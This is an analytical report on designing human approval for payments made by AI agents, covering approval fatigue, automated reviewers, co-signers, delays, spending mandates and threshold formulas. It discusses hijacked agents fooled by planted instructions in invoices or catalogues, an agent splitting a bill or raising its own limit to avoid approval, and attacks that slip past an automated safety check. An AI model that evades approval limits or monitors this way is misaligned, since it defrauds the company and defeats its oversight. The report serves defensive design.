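Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, reviewed 21 agent systems in commercial or public use and found that 15 ask for approval as the agent works. They argue that every current way of reducing approval fatigue has a drawback.

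The simplest way to reduce approval requests is an "always allow" button. Each click stops one type of request but also widens what the agent can do, usually permanently. "Always allow this supplier" could mean allowing payments to a fixed address up to a maximum amount, or to any address that the agent's records list under the supplier's name. The second version would let through the changed-address fraud that the company is worried about.

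A wallet could also learn from past approvals and stop asking about payments that the bookkeeper always accepts. Yan suggests a similar design, in which the software proposes a standing rule after repeated approvals for one recipient. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference. If they are right, the wallet would stop requesting approval because the bookkeeper had stopped reading the requests. Yan's version is safer than a fully automatic one because the user has to confirm the rule, but the person confirming it is the same tired bookkeeper. It would be better for the owner to review proposed rules once a month.

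**Approving a plan or a budget.** On Monday the owner could approve a list of forty suppliers and a weekly total, and the agent could then pay those suppliers up to that total. The rejection rate for plans in Claude Code suggests that people engage more with requests at this level. But the owner would lose the chance to react to anything that happens after Monday, such as a poisoned invoice on Wednesday. The wallet would also have to enforce the approved payees and total, since a hijacked agent won't keep to a plan that exists only in its instructions.

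People may be reluctant to commit in this way. In *Preference Is Not Permission*, Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan (2026) asked 15 people how far a shopping agent should go without checking with them. Even when the product suited the buyer, the evidence was good, the price was normal and the item was returnable, participants withheld permission to buy automatically in 37 of 63 judgments. Together with Yan's results, this suggests that people want an agent to ask before it spends, but often say yes when it does.

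The wallet could batch the bookkeeper's 100 approval requests into one list and show it to her at four o'clock. Zhong and colleagues built a similar system for file changes. It holds an agent's changes in a separate area, lets the agent inspect them and undo its mistakes, and then asks the user to accept or discard the remaining changes. Agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight of 11 tasks with hidden harmful side effects, and the user could still reject the changes in the other three.

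This works because the changes are reversible until the user accepts them. Zhong and colleagues' system asks the user before allowing access to secrets, because reading a secret can't be undone. Payments can't be undone either, so a wallet can batch them only before signing, and suppliers must wait until the user reviews the list. A single approval may also cover a hundred payments, which tempts the user to skim and give a bad one in the middle only a fraction of a second. Sorting new payees and changed addresses to the top would help, but the user would then rely on the sorting software for much of the review.

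An automated reviewer can screen an agent's actions before a human sees them, and Anthropic's check is the clearest published example. A fast first pass gives a yes-or-no answer and leans towards blocking. It flagged 8.5% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 from the company's own staff. A slower second pass reasons about the flagged actions and clears most of them, which cut false alarms to 0.4%. However, the two passes together missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what its user wanted, compared with 6.6% for the first pass alone.

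The check receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the documents it has read. This keeps a hijacked agent's arguments, or text planted in an invoice, from swaying its decision. It also means the check can't trace details to their source. In a payment system, the most important of these could be the supplier's address, which the check can't compare with an invoice it never receives. A payment reviewer would need a supplier list that the agent can't edit.

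Such a filter could give the bookkeeper far more reason to read each request. Suppose again that one payment in 1,000 is bad, and that the filter catches 89% of bad payments and wrongly flags 0.4% of good ones. The filter's rates come from different tests of coding actions, so they only illustrate the idea. Out of 1,000 payments, the filter would flag about four good ones and, on average, 0.89 of a bad one. Nearly one in five of the requests the bookkeeper sees would then be bad, compared with one in 1,000 without the filter, and the company would get a false alarm every two or three days.

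But she could still approve them. In Yan's second group, the model sent all seven unrequested actions to people for approval, and they approved 46%. Explaining why a flagged payment looks wrong might work better than another ordinary prompt, though Yan didn't test this. Claude Code avoids the problem by blocking flagged actions and letting the agent look for another approach. It returns to manual approval only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

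Shimizu and colleagues tested a similar filter on simulated purchases. A second model checked whether the product information answered the buyer's stated concern, and if it didn't, the agent had to ask the buyer. With the most permissive instructions, the agent asked for confirmation 181 times, compared with 657 if it had asked every time, and the filter stopped every purchase that lacked good evidence. The test was fairly easy because the researchers had written the evidence to be clearly sufficient or insufficient. The filter also checked only whether the product information addressed the buyer's concern, so it wouldn't have noticed a fraudulent payee.

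A company that uses an automated reviewer mainly gives up knowing what it lets through. Michael and Roesner tried five commercial agents and found that users often have to choose between frequent prompts and automated review that they can neither inspect nor control. Attackers can also practise against a reviewer. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked Anthropic's automated check with examples designed to fool it. The check missed 12% of them, and still missed 7% after Anthropic strengthened it.

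### When two approvers rely on each other

A company worried about a tired bookkeeper might require the owner's signature as well. If each person alone catches a share *c* of bad payments, and their mistakes are independent, the two together catch

1 − (1 − *c*)²

If one person's catch rate is 13.6%, as in Anthropic's experiment, adding a second person would raise it to about 25%. If one person's catch rate is 50%, a second would raise it to 75%.

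Independence is a generous assumption. The owner may see that the bookkeeper has already signed and assume that she has checked the invoice. The bookkeeper may sign quickly because she knows that the owner will look next. If the presence of a colleague lowers each person's own catch rate to *q*, the second approver makes things worse whenever

*q* < 1 − √(1 − *c*)

If an approver working alone would catch half of all bad payments, two approvers must each catch about 29% to do as well together. If both relax to 25%, they catch about 44% between them, less than either would have caught alone.

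No experiment seems to have measured how far human co-signers of agent payments relax in this way. The nearest support concerns people who rely on machines. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes how reviewers come to trust automated output, stop forming their own understanding of the task, and may eventually lose the skill to check it. A trusted colleague can probably have a similar effect, particularly one with a long record of being right.

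Two people can make the same mistake even if neither relaxes. The signers at Bybit all trusted the same altered web page, and an owner and a bookkeeper who read the same false invoice may both believe it. In Anthropic's experiment, the testers and the automated check together stopped 943 commands, compared with about 953 if their errors had been independent. The commands that people caught were mostly easy for the check to catch too.

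A second approver is more useful if she checks something different from the first. The bookkeeper could confirm that the goods arrived and that the amount matches the order, while the owner compares the wallet address with one the supplier gave her by phone. Neither can then assume that the other has already done the check assigned to her. It would also help if each decided before seeing the other's answer, but a shared signing queue makes this difficult because the last signer usually knows that only her signature is missing.

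The agent signs every payment it proposes, including those an attacker has tricked it into proposing, so its signature is not an independent review. A tired bookkeeper may still treat it as one when only one person has to sign, as in the company's 2-of-3 account.

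## The delay that co-signing adds

The packaging supplier isn't paid until the bookkeeper signs. Safe estimates that approvals take minutes or hours, and nearly all of the difference comes from waiting for a person to look at the request, which she may do right away on her phone or only after a night's sleep.

### From request to confirmation

Software adds very little delay. *Right to History* (2026), which proposes a verifiable record of agents' actions, timed the software steps of holding an action and releasing it after approval. They took about 3 milliseconds in eight trials with a simulated human.

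Confirmation on the blockchain usually takes seconds. *Fairly Compensated Distributed Information Retrieval and Augmentation for AI Agents* (2026) measured averages of 10.7 to 16.5 seconds for three operations on Sepolia, an Ethereum test network. Most of that time was spent waiting for the next block. A supplier who requires finality waits about 16 minutes on Ethereum, but less than a second on Arc.

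People spent 16 to 39 seconds reading in Hossain and colleagues' experiment. A careful wallet signer probably needs several minutes. *Multisig SOP*, a set of rules for people who sign for Safe accounts, tells them to confirm the request on a separate channel, simulate the transaction, compute its hashes with another tool and compare them with those on the hardware signer's screen. Signing then takes only a touch or a PIN.

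That leaves the time before the approver notices the alert and opens the request, and the time spent gathering any further signatures. The best figures come from an undated page by Threshold Network, a crypto project that keeps funds in five Safe accounts. Threshold Network's *How fast do the five Safes move today?* gives the time to execution for 1,477 transactions:

| Account | Signatures required | Transactions | Median | Mean | Standard deviation |
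|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council | 6 of 9 | 434 | 10 h 42 min | 11 h 37 min | 7 h 18 min |
| Treasury | 5 of 9 | 735 | 8 h 45 min | 9 h 51 min | 6 h 46 min |
| IG | 5 of 9 | 95 | 7 h 16 min | 8 h 36 min | 6 h 35 min |
| MG | 5 of 8 | 193 | 2 h 18 min | 7 h 8 min | 8 h 37 min |
| Foundation | 6 of 10 | 20 | 15 h 10 min | 11 h 41 min | 7 h 53 min |

In almost every case, the transaction went through within one block of the last signature, so the hours of delay came from waiting for people to sign. The company's wait should be shorter, because it needs only one person's signature and these accounts need five or six. But nobody seems to have published measurements of how long people take to approve payments that an AI agent proposes, or how much of that time they take to notice the request, open it and read it. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) lists approval latency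 among the evidence that a firm should collect if its agent depends on human approval. The company could collect this data easily by logging when it sends each alert, when someone opens the request and when someone signs.

The company should look at human-approved payments separately from the rest. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (2026) models a system that handles some cases automatically and sends others to people. The delays form two clusters, and the average depends mainly on how many cases go to people. If the company's 95 small payments take seconds and its five large ones wait two hours, the average is about six minutes, although no supplier waits close to that long.

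### How the wait grows with the quorum

Suppose that approvers respond independently and that their response times follow an exponential distribution with mean *M*. An approver who has been silent for an hour is then as likely to respond in the next minute as one who has just been asked.

With *n* approvers, the first response arrives after *M*/*n* on average. That leaves *n* − 1 people, and since the time already spent waiting makes no difference to them, the next response takes another *M*/(*n* − 1). The expected wait for the *k*-th response is therefore

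*M* × (1/*n* + 1/(*n* − 1) + … + 1/(*n* − *k* + 1))

The agent signs immediately, so *k* and *n* count only people. If *M* is 30 minutes, the company's 2-of-3 account, which needs either the owner or the bookkeeper, waits 15 minutes on average. Requiring both would triple the wait to 45 minutes, because the account would have to wait for the slower person. The 3-of-5 account, with one agent and four people, needs two human signatures but waits only 17.5 minutes on average, because it doesn't have to wait for the two slowest people.

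### Nights, weekends and shared absences

Threshold Network's figures don't fit this model well. If all its signers were equally quick, the MG account would be slower than the two 5-of-9 accounts, because it has fewer people to choose from. But its mean wait is shorter than either of theirs, so the choice of signers seems to matter more than small differences in the quorum. The waits also vary too much, with standard deviations of 63% to 121% of the mean, whereas independent exponential responses would give roughly 40% to 50%.

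A likely reason for the delay is that signers are often away at the same time. According to Threshold Network, each account has a "power signer" who starts 30% to 60% of the proposals, and the account stalls while that person sleeps.

If the company's owner and bookkeeper both work from nine to five on weekdays, a request that arrives at 6 p.m. on Friday waits 63 hours before either of them is at a desk. An agent can make requests at any hour, and a request that arrives at a random time in the week waits about 15 hours on average for the office to open. Adding a third approver with the same working hours doesn't shorten that wait. A larger pool of approvers also doesn't help on a public holiday, or when the app that carries the alerts stops working.

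Threshold Network suggests having a signer in each major time zone, sending automatic alerts and reminders, and asking signers to sign within 60 minutes during office hours. A firm with two approvers can't cover every major time zone, but it can send reminders and avoid having both approvers on holiday at once. *Multisig SOP* is much less strict, requiring signers to be ready to approve within 48 hours, or 24 in an emergency, and to tell a coordinator when they will be unavailable.

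### What expires while a payment waits

Web services set some of the shortest deadlines. In x402, the seller states how long the buyer has to complete a payment, and an example in PayAI's x402 reference allows 60 seconds. *When HTTP 402 Meets the Blockchain* (2026) explains that a facilitator must reject an expired authorisation, and Fireblocks' developer documentation describes the resulting error as "quote expired". Even with the company's 15-minute average wait, a person would respond within 60 seconds only about 6% of the time.

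The wallet could set the expiry time when the person signs instead of when the agent drafts the payment. But the seller may have changed the price or closed the connection before the person signs. It would be better for the person to approve a maximum price and let the agent fetch a fresh quote afterwards.

Approval requests can expire too. *AESP* (2026), a proposed protocol for human control of agents' spending, queues payments that break the rules for review and rejects them if nobody responds within a time limit, which is 30 minutes by default. Under the exponential model, about 14% of the company's requests would expire this way, or 60% if both people had to approve. Threshold Network's median waits are all longer than two hours, so most of its transactions would expire under the same limit.

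After a rejection, the agent can at least try something else. While it waits for an answer, it may have nothing to do if its next step depends on the purchase. An agent with other invoices to process can carry on with those if its designer has let it set one task aside.

Very long deadlines create a different danger. Zellic's *Time-out is bundled with the multisig request* describes a multisignature contract in which each request carried its own expiry time. A malicious member could submit a request that practically never expired and take as long as needed to compromise the other members. Replacing members wouldn't have affected requests already made. The developers switched to a fixed limit that the main contract enforces.

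A group on Solana that needs hours to gather signatures may use a durable nonce, which keeps signatures valid for longer. The Drift attackers used the same feature to keep their signatures valid. The security firm OtterSec (2025) points out that a durable nonce needs an account on the blockchain, so software can check for one before a person signs.

A slow approval can also hold up other payments. A Safe account's ordinary transactions must execute in the order of their serial numbers. If the agent gives the $4,200 payment number 41 and the bookkeeper ignores it, she and the agent can still sign number 42, but the account won't execute it until someone executes or replaces 41. The 95 small payments avoid this because the spending-limit module doesn't use those numbers.

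### An invoice, a trade and a payment of a few cents

When a supplier's bill is due in 30 days, waiting overnight for approval usually does no harm. The agent can request approval several days before the due date, so the bookkeeper has time to phone the supplier even if a weekend falls in between.

Delay does more harm to a trade, because the price can move before the order is approved. Suppose a token's price has an annual volatility of 60%. A typical move is then about 0.3% in 15 minutes, but about 2% in 10 hours and 42 minutes, the median wait for Threshold Network's Council account. Traders usually set the worst price they will accept, so a delayed order can't go through at a worse one. But a delayed order to buy goes through if the price has fallen and fails if it has risen much, so the company would tend to miss the purchases that the agent got right.

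A short pause can still be useful. *When Friction Helps* (2026) found that people preferred blockchain applications without a confirmation step, but could make worse decisions without it. This supports asking a trader to confirm an order while she is at the screen, but not leaving the order unconfirmed overnight.

Approving each payment individually is impractical when payments are only a few cents, even if each approval is fast. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports 11.64 million x402 payments on the Base network in the 30 days to early August, averaging 5.5 cents each. The average buyer made 689 payments totaling $38. If a person took 16 seconds to approve each one, the fastest median in Hossain and colleagues' experiment, approving all 689 would take about three hours.

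Other data show the same small sizes. FintecDaily's *1.38 亿笔链上支付之后，AI Agent 到底在买什么？* (2026) reports Chainalysis's finding that 87% of the more than 138 million x402 payments on Base up to September were for between 0.01 and 10 cents. In *Who's Actually Paying?*, Hodge (2026) counted 198.9 million payments across three networks, worth $52.7 million in total. He observes that a confirmation step or review queue has "nowhere to sit", because the agent signs and the facilitator broadcasts with no review in between.

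These totals are a poor measure of how much agents buy. Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, found that about 85% of x402 payments on Base over 280 days were self-dealing or stayed within groups of linked wallets. After removing suspicious payments, Hodge estimated that only 0.6% to 7.5% of the remaining value appeared to come from agents. Genuine agent purchases may therefore have a different average size, but a service that charges a cent per request will still need some other form of approval.

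### Approving before the agent starts

One alternative is for a person to approve limits in advance, which Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) supports. A user who is present approves the final purchase and payment. If she will be absent, she first signs an "open" mandate that sets constraints, and the agent later signs a "closed" mandate for a particular purchase within them. AP2's *Core Concepts* gives the example of buying tickets as soon as they go on sale, when even a prompt approver might be too late.

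According to Eco's *AP2 Agent Payments Protocol Explained*, an open mandate can restrict the merchants, items, payees, total budget, amount per payment and dates. It must also include the agent's public key, so another agent can't use the mandate. The specification recommends the shortest expiry that lets the agent finish its task.

Verifiable Intent, which Mastercard announced with Google in March 2026, makes a similar distinction. Its project description, in Ecosyste.ms' *Verifiable Intent*, contrasts an order for three tennis balls at $5.99, where the user confirms the final values, with an instruction to buy a racket and balls for under $300 from a named shop, where the agent chooses. The FIDO Alliance explains that the user completes a biometric check before the agent can buy anything. Merchants can still look at what the user authorised and decide whether to ask for further confirmation,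 according to The Paypers' *Mastercard introduces Verifiable Intent co-developed with Google*, so a purchase made overnight may have to wait until the user wakes up.

The owner could give the agent an advance mandate to make one payment of between $3,000 and $5,000 to the packaging supplier that week, at a fixed address. The agent could then pay at any hour, but the company's wallet would have to enforce these terms.

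The wallet itself can enforce limits on a temporary key. For example, a smart account could accept a key from the agent for one day, only for payments to one web service, and up to a total of $5. The owner's single approval would then cover hundreds of tiny payments. A thief who stole the key could spend only what remained of the $5, and only at that service.

The Machine Payments Protocol, from the payment companies Stripe and Tempo, offers a similar feature called "sessions". According to Dune, a blockchain data company, an agent authorises a spending limit and then streams small payments without a blockchain transaction for each one. This also saves the confirmation time. A session involves human approval only if the wallet requires a person to open it or set its limit; otherwise the agent approves its own budget.

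When signers approve a budget in advance, the delay comes mostly at renewal. If a weekly budget runs out at 6 p.m. on Friday, the agent can't buy anything until the signers return on Monday. The wallet should therefore request a new budget during working hours, well before the old one runs out.

### Paying unless someone objects

The human can also act later. Chainscore Labs, a blockchain consultancy, describes an add-on for Safe accounts that holds a transaction for a set time, during which the signers can cancel it.

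A company can use such a waiting period after approval. If the agent and the bookkeeper sign a payment at ten on Tuesday, for example, the account could hold it until ten on Wednesday. This lets the owner stop payment on a false invoice that the bookkeeper missed or submitted herself, without having to sign every genuine one, but suppliers wait a day longer for their money.

The delay has to start when the last required signer approves the transaction. CodeHawks' *Timelock is tied to proposal time, not final confirmation* (2025) describes a contract that started it when someone proposed the transaction. If the agent proposed a payment on Monday with a 24-hour delay and the bookkeeper gave the final signature on Wednesday, the payment could go out immediately, leaving the owner no time to object.

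Alternatively, the waiting period can replace approval altogether. It starts when the agent signs, and the payment goes through unless a person cancels it. Starting at the proposal makes sense here because there is no later approval. Genuine payments go out on schedule even if both people are busy, but a bad payment also goes out if neither of them notices it.

A 24-hour window that opens on Friday evening closes before anybody returns to work. Even a signer who meets *Multisig SOP*'s 48-hour standard could miss it. The company would need a window of at least 64 hours to cover an ordinary weekend, and a longer one for a holiday. Alternatively, it could count only working hours.

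Cancelling a pending payment should take only one person. If it needs the account's usual two signatures, the owner has to reach the bookkeeper before the payment goes through, because a hijacked agent won't sign. If one person can cancel, she or a thief with her key could block every payment, but the company can recover from that more easily than from a theft.

### When nobody answers

The arrangements differ most when the people responsible are asleep, ill or simply not looking:

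| Arrangement | If nobody answers | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Human signature on each payment | The payment waits and may block later ones | Late bills and missed trades |
| Human signature within a time limit | The system rejects the request | The agent has to ask again or abandon the task |
| Mandate or budget signed in advance | The agent keeps paying until the money or time runs out | Bad payments within the limits, then a sudden stop |
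| Temporary key | The agent keeps paying until the account stops accepting the key | The same, but the account enforces the limits |
| Right to cancel after approval | The approved payment goes through | Nobody catches the approver's mistake |
| Right to cancel instead of approval | The agent's payment goes through | Nobody has checked the payment at all |

Some approvers never answer because they have lost their keys or left. Ray and Saraswathi's falling signature threshold is meant for that case. They find that the best wait before the threshold falls is longer when keys are better protected, and also when owners can reach their keys more easily. A weekend would be far too short a wait, because two approvers who were just taking the weekend off would count as missing.

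An attacker who controls the agent can also choose when to attempt a theft. If the company pays unless someone objects, Friday evening is the best time to try. That timing gains him nothing when the account requires the bookkeeper's signature, because the request will still be waiting on Monday.

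## Which payments go to a human, and where to set the limit

The company's only rule so far has been that the owner or the bookkeeper must approve any payment above $1,000. It sends a routine $4,200 payment to the bookkeeper but lets the agent pay $800 to an address it found in an email that morning, although the $800 payment is more likely to be fraudulent. Wallets therefore tend to combine an approval limit with other triggers.

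Ripple's *Policy examples*, written for customers of its custody service, covers most of the usual cases. A transfer of 5 ETH or more needs approval from one transaction operator and two compliance staff. A smaller transfer to an unregistered address needs two of each. When both rules apply, the large-transfer rule takes priority, so sending 5 ETH or more to an unregistered address oddly takes one operator fewer than sending a smaller amount there. Registering a smart contract as a destination takes two system operators and one person from compliance. Changing the rules takes two policy operators and two compliance staff.

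Software alone can approve transfers to trusted addresses. Ripple intends its large-transfer rule to override this, but as written, that rule applies only when a human operator makes the request. A bot's request to send 100 ETH to a trusted address would therefore apparently need no human approval. A company that adapts rules like these should check that they cover requests from its agent.

### MetaMask's Guard Mode and Beast Mode

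MetaMask's *Trading modes* compares the two sets of rules available in the company's wallet for agents. Guard Mode, the recommended one, keeps lists of permitted networks, addresses and token recipients, and limits how much can leave the wallet in any 24 hours. Anything outside the lists or over the limit waits for the owner's approval. Beast Mode drops the lists and the limit, and requires approval only for transactions that a scan marks as malicious or risky. A payment to a fraudster's new address might well pass that scan, because an ordinary transfer contains little for it to detect.

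Neither mode has a limit for single payments, so Guard Mode doesn't suit the company well. Suppose its 95 small payments average $200 and its five large ones average $4,000, for a total of $39,000 a day. If the owner sets the 24-hour limit at $45,000, the agent can pay $4,200, or even $40,000, to a listed supplier without asking anyone. If she sets it at $25,000, the bookkeeper has to approve any payment that would exceed the limit, which could be an $80 phone bill.

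The running total is also approximate. According to MetaMask's *Outflow policy*, the service simulates each transaction to estimate its dollar value. Swapping $10 of USDC for ether and then the ether for another token counts as $20, although nothing has left the owner's control. More seriously, the total leaves out signatures such as those for Permit2, which can let someone take tokens later. When the service can't simulate a transaction, only the lists protect the owner.

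### The eight checks in AESP

*AESP* has a longer set of rules. Its software runs eight checks in a fixed order, shown here with the values from a sample policy for testing:

| Check | Sample policy |
|---|---|
| 1. Amount of the payment | At most 100 |
| 2. Time of day | 09:00 to 21:00 |
| 3. Recipient | One of 10 addresses |
| 4. Blockchain | One of three |
| 5. Type of operation | One of four |
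| 6. First payment | A person reviews it |
| 7. Balance left afterwards | At least 10 |
| 8. Running totals | 500 in 24 hours, 2,000 in seven days, 5,000 in a calendar month |

A payment that passes all eight of a policy's checks goes through automatically. If it fails one, the software tries the agent's other policies, and if none allows the payment, it asks the owner. A forgotten policy can therefore let through a payment that a stricter one would not allow. The same can happen at Turnkey.

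Some of the checks are narrower than they sound. The sixth applies to the agent's first payment under a policy, not its first payment to each supplier, so only the third detects a new payee, and it passes every address if the list is empty. The amounts apply to each token separately, so an agent with a daily limit of 500 in each of two dollar stablecoins can spend 1,000.

The eight checks only determine whether the owner sees a payment. None of them blocks it, so an owner who approves everything gets no protection from them. MetaMask's wallet likewise lets the owner approve a transaction that its scan has marked as malicious. A company may want some rules that nobody can override with one click, such as a ban on payments to a known thief.

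AESP's software reads the amount and recipient from the transaction rather than relying on the agent's description, and sends anything it can't read to the owner. This protects the company only if the agent has no other way to get a signature. The planned tests of these checks have no published results yet.

### Why the company needs a running total

A limit on each payment doesn't limit the total. If the company's account holds $300,000 and the agent can pay up to $1,000 at a time without human approval, a hijacked agent can empty the account with 300 payments. It could also split the $4,200 bill into five payments of $840. An agent that hasn't been hijacked might do the same to finish its task if it learns that large payments get stuck.

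Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, give a hypothetical example in which no single payment looks alarming. A purchasing agent may spend up to 50,000 rupees per order. An instruction planted in a vendor's catalogue makes it ignore a rival's quotes, and it places 40 orders at 20% above the market price before the monthly review. If every order were at the limit, the company would have spent 2 million rupees and overpaid by about 333,000. A clerk who misread the page might place one bad order, but the agent repeats the mistake until somebody corrects the page or stops it.

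With a cap on the total, the company can work out the most it could lose without anyone's approval:

maximum loss = daily cap × days until someone notices

Suppose the company caps the agent's unapproved payments at $25,000 in any 24 hours, somewhat above the usual $19,000. If a theft starts at 6 p.m. on Friday and the owner finds it at 9 a.m. on Monday, the company could lose $75,000, because any part of a day counts as a whole one and the theft therefore lasts three days. If nobody looks until the monthly statement, the thief could empty the account in 12 days.

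Caps over longer periods limit losses when a theft goes unnoticed. Under AESP's sample policy, seven days at the daily limit would come to 3,500, but the weekly limit stops the agent at 2,000. How the software measures a day also matters. If the company's daily cap reset at midnight, a thief could take $25,000 just before midnight and another $25,000 just after.

The software also has to count payments that are still in progress. Otherwise, a hijacked agent could submit 50 at once, and each might pass because none of the others had been added to the total yet. AESP reserves the money in the same step as the check, and keeps it reserved after releasing a signature, because the agent could still use the signature. MetaMask adds a payment to the total only after submitting it successfully, so a burst of payments might get through unless the service also reserves the money somehow. Even with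 perfect counting, an agent can spend the whole daily allowance in seconds.

The formula holds only if the cap covers every way of moving money and the agent cannot raise the cap. The cap does not cover Permit2 signatures in MetaMask's wallet or additional tokens in AESP, so the formula fails in both cases.

### Who can change the limit

Raising an approval limit must require at least the same approval as a payment above that limit. Suppose a $4,200 payment needs the bookkeeper's approval, but the agent can change the limit by itself. The agent can then raise the limit to $5,000, make the payment without approval, and lower the limit again.

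In a setup Privy describes, a company's server can make transfers up to a limit, such as 1,000 USDC, by itself, and larger ones need approval from a quorum of people. The same quorum owns the policy that contains the limit, so raising the limit takes as many approvals as a large payment.

There is a good case for requiring stronger approval for a rule change than for a payment, since one bad rule puts every later payment at risk. Ripple's examples require four approvals for a rule change and three for a large transfer. AESP requires a fingerprint or face scan to raise a budget, widen an agent's powers or clear the list of permitted addresses. It requires only an ordinary confirmation to add an address, remove the time window, lower the minimum balance, stop reviewing first payments or extend a policy's expiry date.

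Adding an address may be the most dangerous of these changes for the company, because once a fraudster's address is on the list, the agent can keep paying it up to the cap.

Tightening a rule needs less protection than loosening one. MetaMask's wallet switches from Beast Mode to the stricter Guard Mode immediately, but requires the owner's approval to switch back. A worried owner can therefore act at once, and the worst a hijacked agent can do by tightening a rule is hold up payments.

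Control over who counts as an approver needs the same care. In Ripple's examples, two system operators can create users and change their roles. As written, those two could give new accounts the policy and compliance roles and use those accounts to approve any rule change, so two people could meet the requirement for four approvals.

### A simple formula for the approval limit

None of this explains why the company's approval limit should be $1,000. A simple way to choose one is to compare what a review saves with what it costs. Let *p* be the chance that a payment is wrong, *c* the catch rate, *A* the amount, and *k* the cost of the review plus the cost of the delay. A review pays for itself when

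*p* × *c* × *A* > *k*

The approval limit is therefore

*A* = *k* / (*p* × *c*)

Suppose, for illustration, that one payment in 1,000 is wrong and that reviewing and delaying a payment costs $2. If the bookkeeper catches 80% of wrong payments, the limit is 2 / (0.001 × 0.8), or $2,500. If she catches only 13.6%, the share of dangerous coding commands that Anthropic's testers caught, the limit rises to about $14,700.

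A careless reviewer therefore justifies a higher limit, because her reviews cost as much as a careful person's but save less. On the $4,200 payment, a review saves $3.36 on average at the higher catch rate and 57 cents at the lower one. She would need to catch about 48% of wrong payments to justify the $2 cost of reviewing it. Improving her catch rate would usually be better than raising the limit to $14,700.

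Under the same formula, new payees should have their own limit. If one in 20 payments to a new or changed address is wrong, the limit for those payments is $50 at an 80% catch rate. For a long-standing supplier at a familiar address, where perhaps one payment in 10,000 is wrong, it is $25,000. A single limit for both would waste the bookkeeper's time on payments to the old supplier and miss most of the risk in payments to the new one.

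The company will find *p* hard to estimate. Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, calculates that it takes about 2,995 cases without an error to be 95% confident that the error rate is below one in 1,000. The company makes that many payments in 30 working days, but that many large payments would take about 600. The calculation also assumes that payments are independent, and bills from the same supplier often aren't. Halving *p* doubles the limit, so the company should treat any limit it calculates as a rough guide.

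### Published versions of the rule

Banks face much the same choice when they decide which transfers to investigate. *Instance-Dependent Cost-Sensitive Learning for Detecting Transfer Fraud* (Höppner, Baesens and colleagues, 2020) shows that a bank should investigate when the probability of fraud exceeds the cost of an investigation divided by the amount of the transfer. In the paper's example, a €1,000 transfer has a 10% chance of fraud, so letting it through costs €100 on average. An investigation costs €10, so the bank should investigate even though the transfer is probably legitimate.

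DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, derive a similar rule for AI agents. An agent should escalate a decision to a person when its confidence that it is right falls below

1 − (cost of review / cost of an error)

If an error costs the whole payment, this is equivalent to the bank's rule and to the company's formula with a catch rate of 100%. For the $4,200 payment and a $2 review, the agent should ask unless it is more than 99.95% sure.

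Lonkar allows for a reviewer who makes mistakes. If *r* is the chance that an error remains after review, the required confidence becomes

1 − *r* − (cost of review / cost of an error)

If the reviewer introduces no errors of her own, the only wrong payments left after review are the ones she misses, so *r* = *p*(1 − *c*). Substituting this gives the company's formula.

To apply the rule itself, the agent would need an accurate estimate of its own chance of error. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight language models, several of them now well behind the best, on tasks such as predicting loan approvals and hotel cancellations. The models overestimated their accuracy in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition. The confidence level at which they acted alone also varied greatly, and neither model size nor type predicted it.

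With training, one model learned to make the right choice almost every time when the prompt told it how accurate the prediction was. Without that information, it made up accuracy figures and was right about 84% of the time. The arithmetic is easy for a model, but to decide on the $4,200 payment, it must tell 99.95% from 99.9%, and an error of one percentage point is about 20 times that difference. An agent fooled by a false invoice may also be very confident. The company should therefore base its rules on facts the wallet can check, such as the amount and the address, and treat the agent's doubts as an extra reason to ask a human.

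### When reviewers run short of time

The formula treats each payment separately, but the bookkeeper has limited time. If she can review five payments a day, *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) shows that she should take the five with the largest expected saving, and stop sooner if a review would cost more than it saves. With the earlier figures, reviewing a $300 payment to a new address saves $10 on average after costs, while reviewing a $4,200 payment with the general one-in-1,000 chance of being wrong saves $1.36, so she should review the $300 payment first.

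Each review also causes more delay when the reviewer is busy, because more payments are waiting behind it. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026) model this in *Queue & AI* and find that it is rational for overloaded reviewers to check fewer of an AI system's outputs and spend less time on each one they check. In their model, outputs wait nine times as long for a reviewer who is busy 90% of the time as for one who is busy half the time, if reviews take equally long. An approval limit that made sense in a quiet month may therefore be too low in a busy one.

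If the company raised the limit whenever the queue grew, it would be least protected when its agent is most active. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends deciding in advance how many reviews a person can handle. When requests exceed that number, it recommends slowing the system down, pausing less important agents or adding reviewers. For supplier bills that aren't due for weeks, slowing down is probably the cheapest option.

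Models of this kind often assume that the reviewer's performance never declines. *Operating Imperfect AI* (2026) assumes perfect human decisions and suggests fatigue as a subject for later work. In *Oversight Has a Capacity* (June 2026), Turan simulated a reviewer who tires. The simulation used 125 actions by coding agents, of which 83 were dangerous enough to need approval or blocking. A language model and some fixed rules gave each action a risk score, and actions above a certain score went to the reviewer. The simulated reviewer caught everything up to a set capacity. After that, reliability fell by two percentage points with each review until it reached 20%.

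| Reviewer's capacity | Best share to review | Dangerous actions missed at that share | Dangerous actions missed when reviewing everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 actions | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 actions | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 actions | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In every case, safety was highest when the reviewer saw only some of the actions, because low-risk requests used up attention needed for dangerous ones. But Turan assumed the fatigue curve rather than measuring it, and acknowledges that the result follows from that assumption. The best policies also pushed the reviewer far beyond capacity. With a capacity of 10, the best policy sent 80 of the 125 actions for review, because even an exhausted reviewer would catch one dangerous action in five, and without review they would all go through.

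The percentages don't apply to the company, because two-thirds of Turan's actions were dangerous, compared with one payment in 1,000 in the example. The general point still seems to apply. Suppose the bookkeeper catches 80% of wrong payments when she reviews only the five large ones, but 13.6% when she reviews all 100. Reviewing five then saves an average of $16 a day and costs $10, while reviewing all 100 saves about $5.30 and costs $200.

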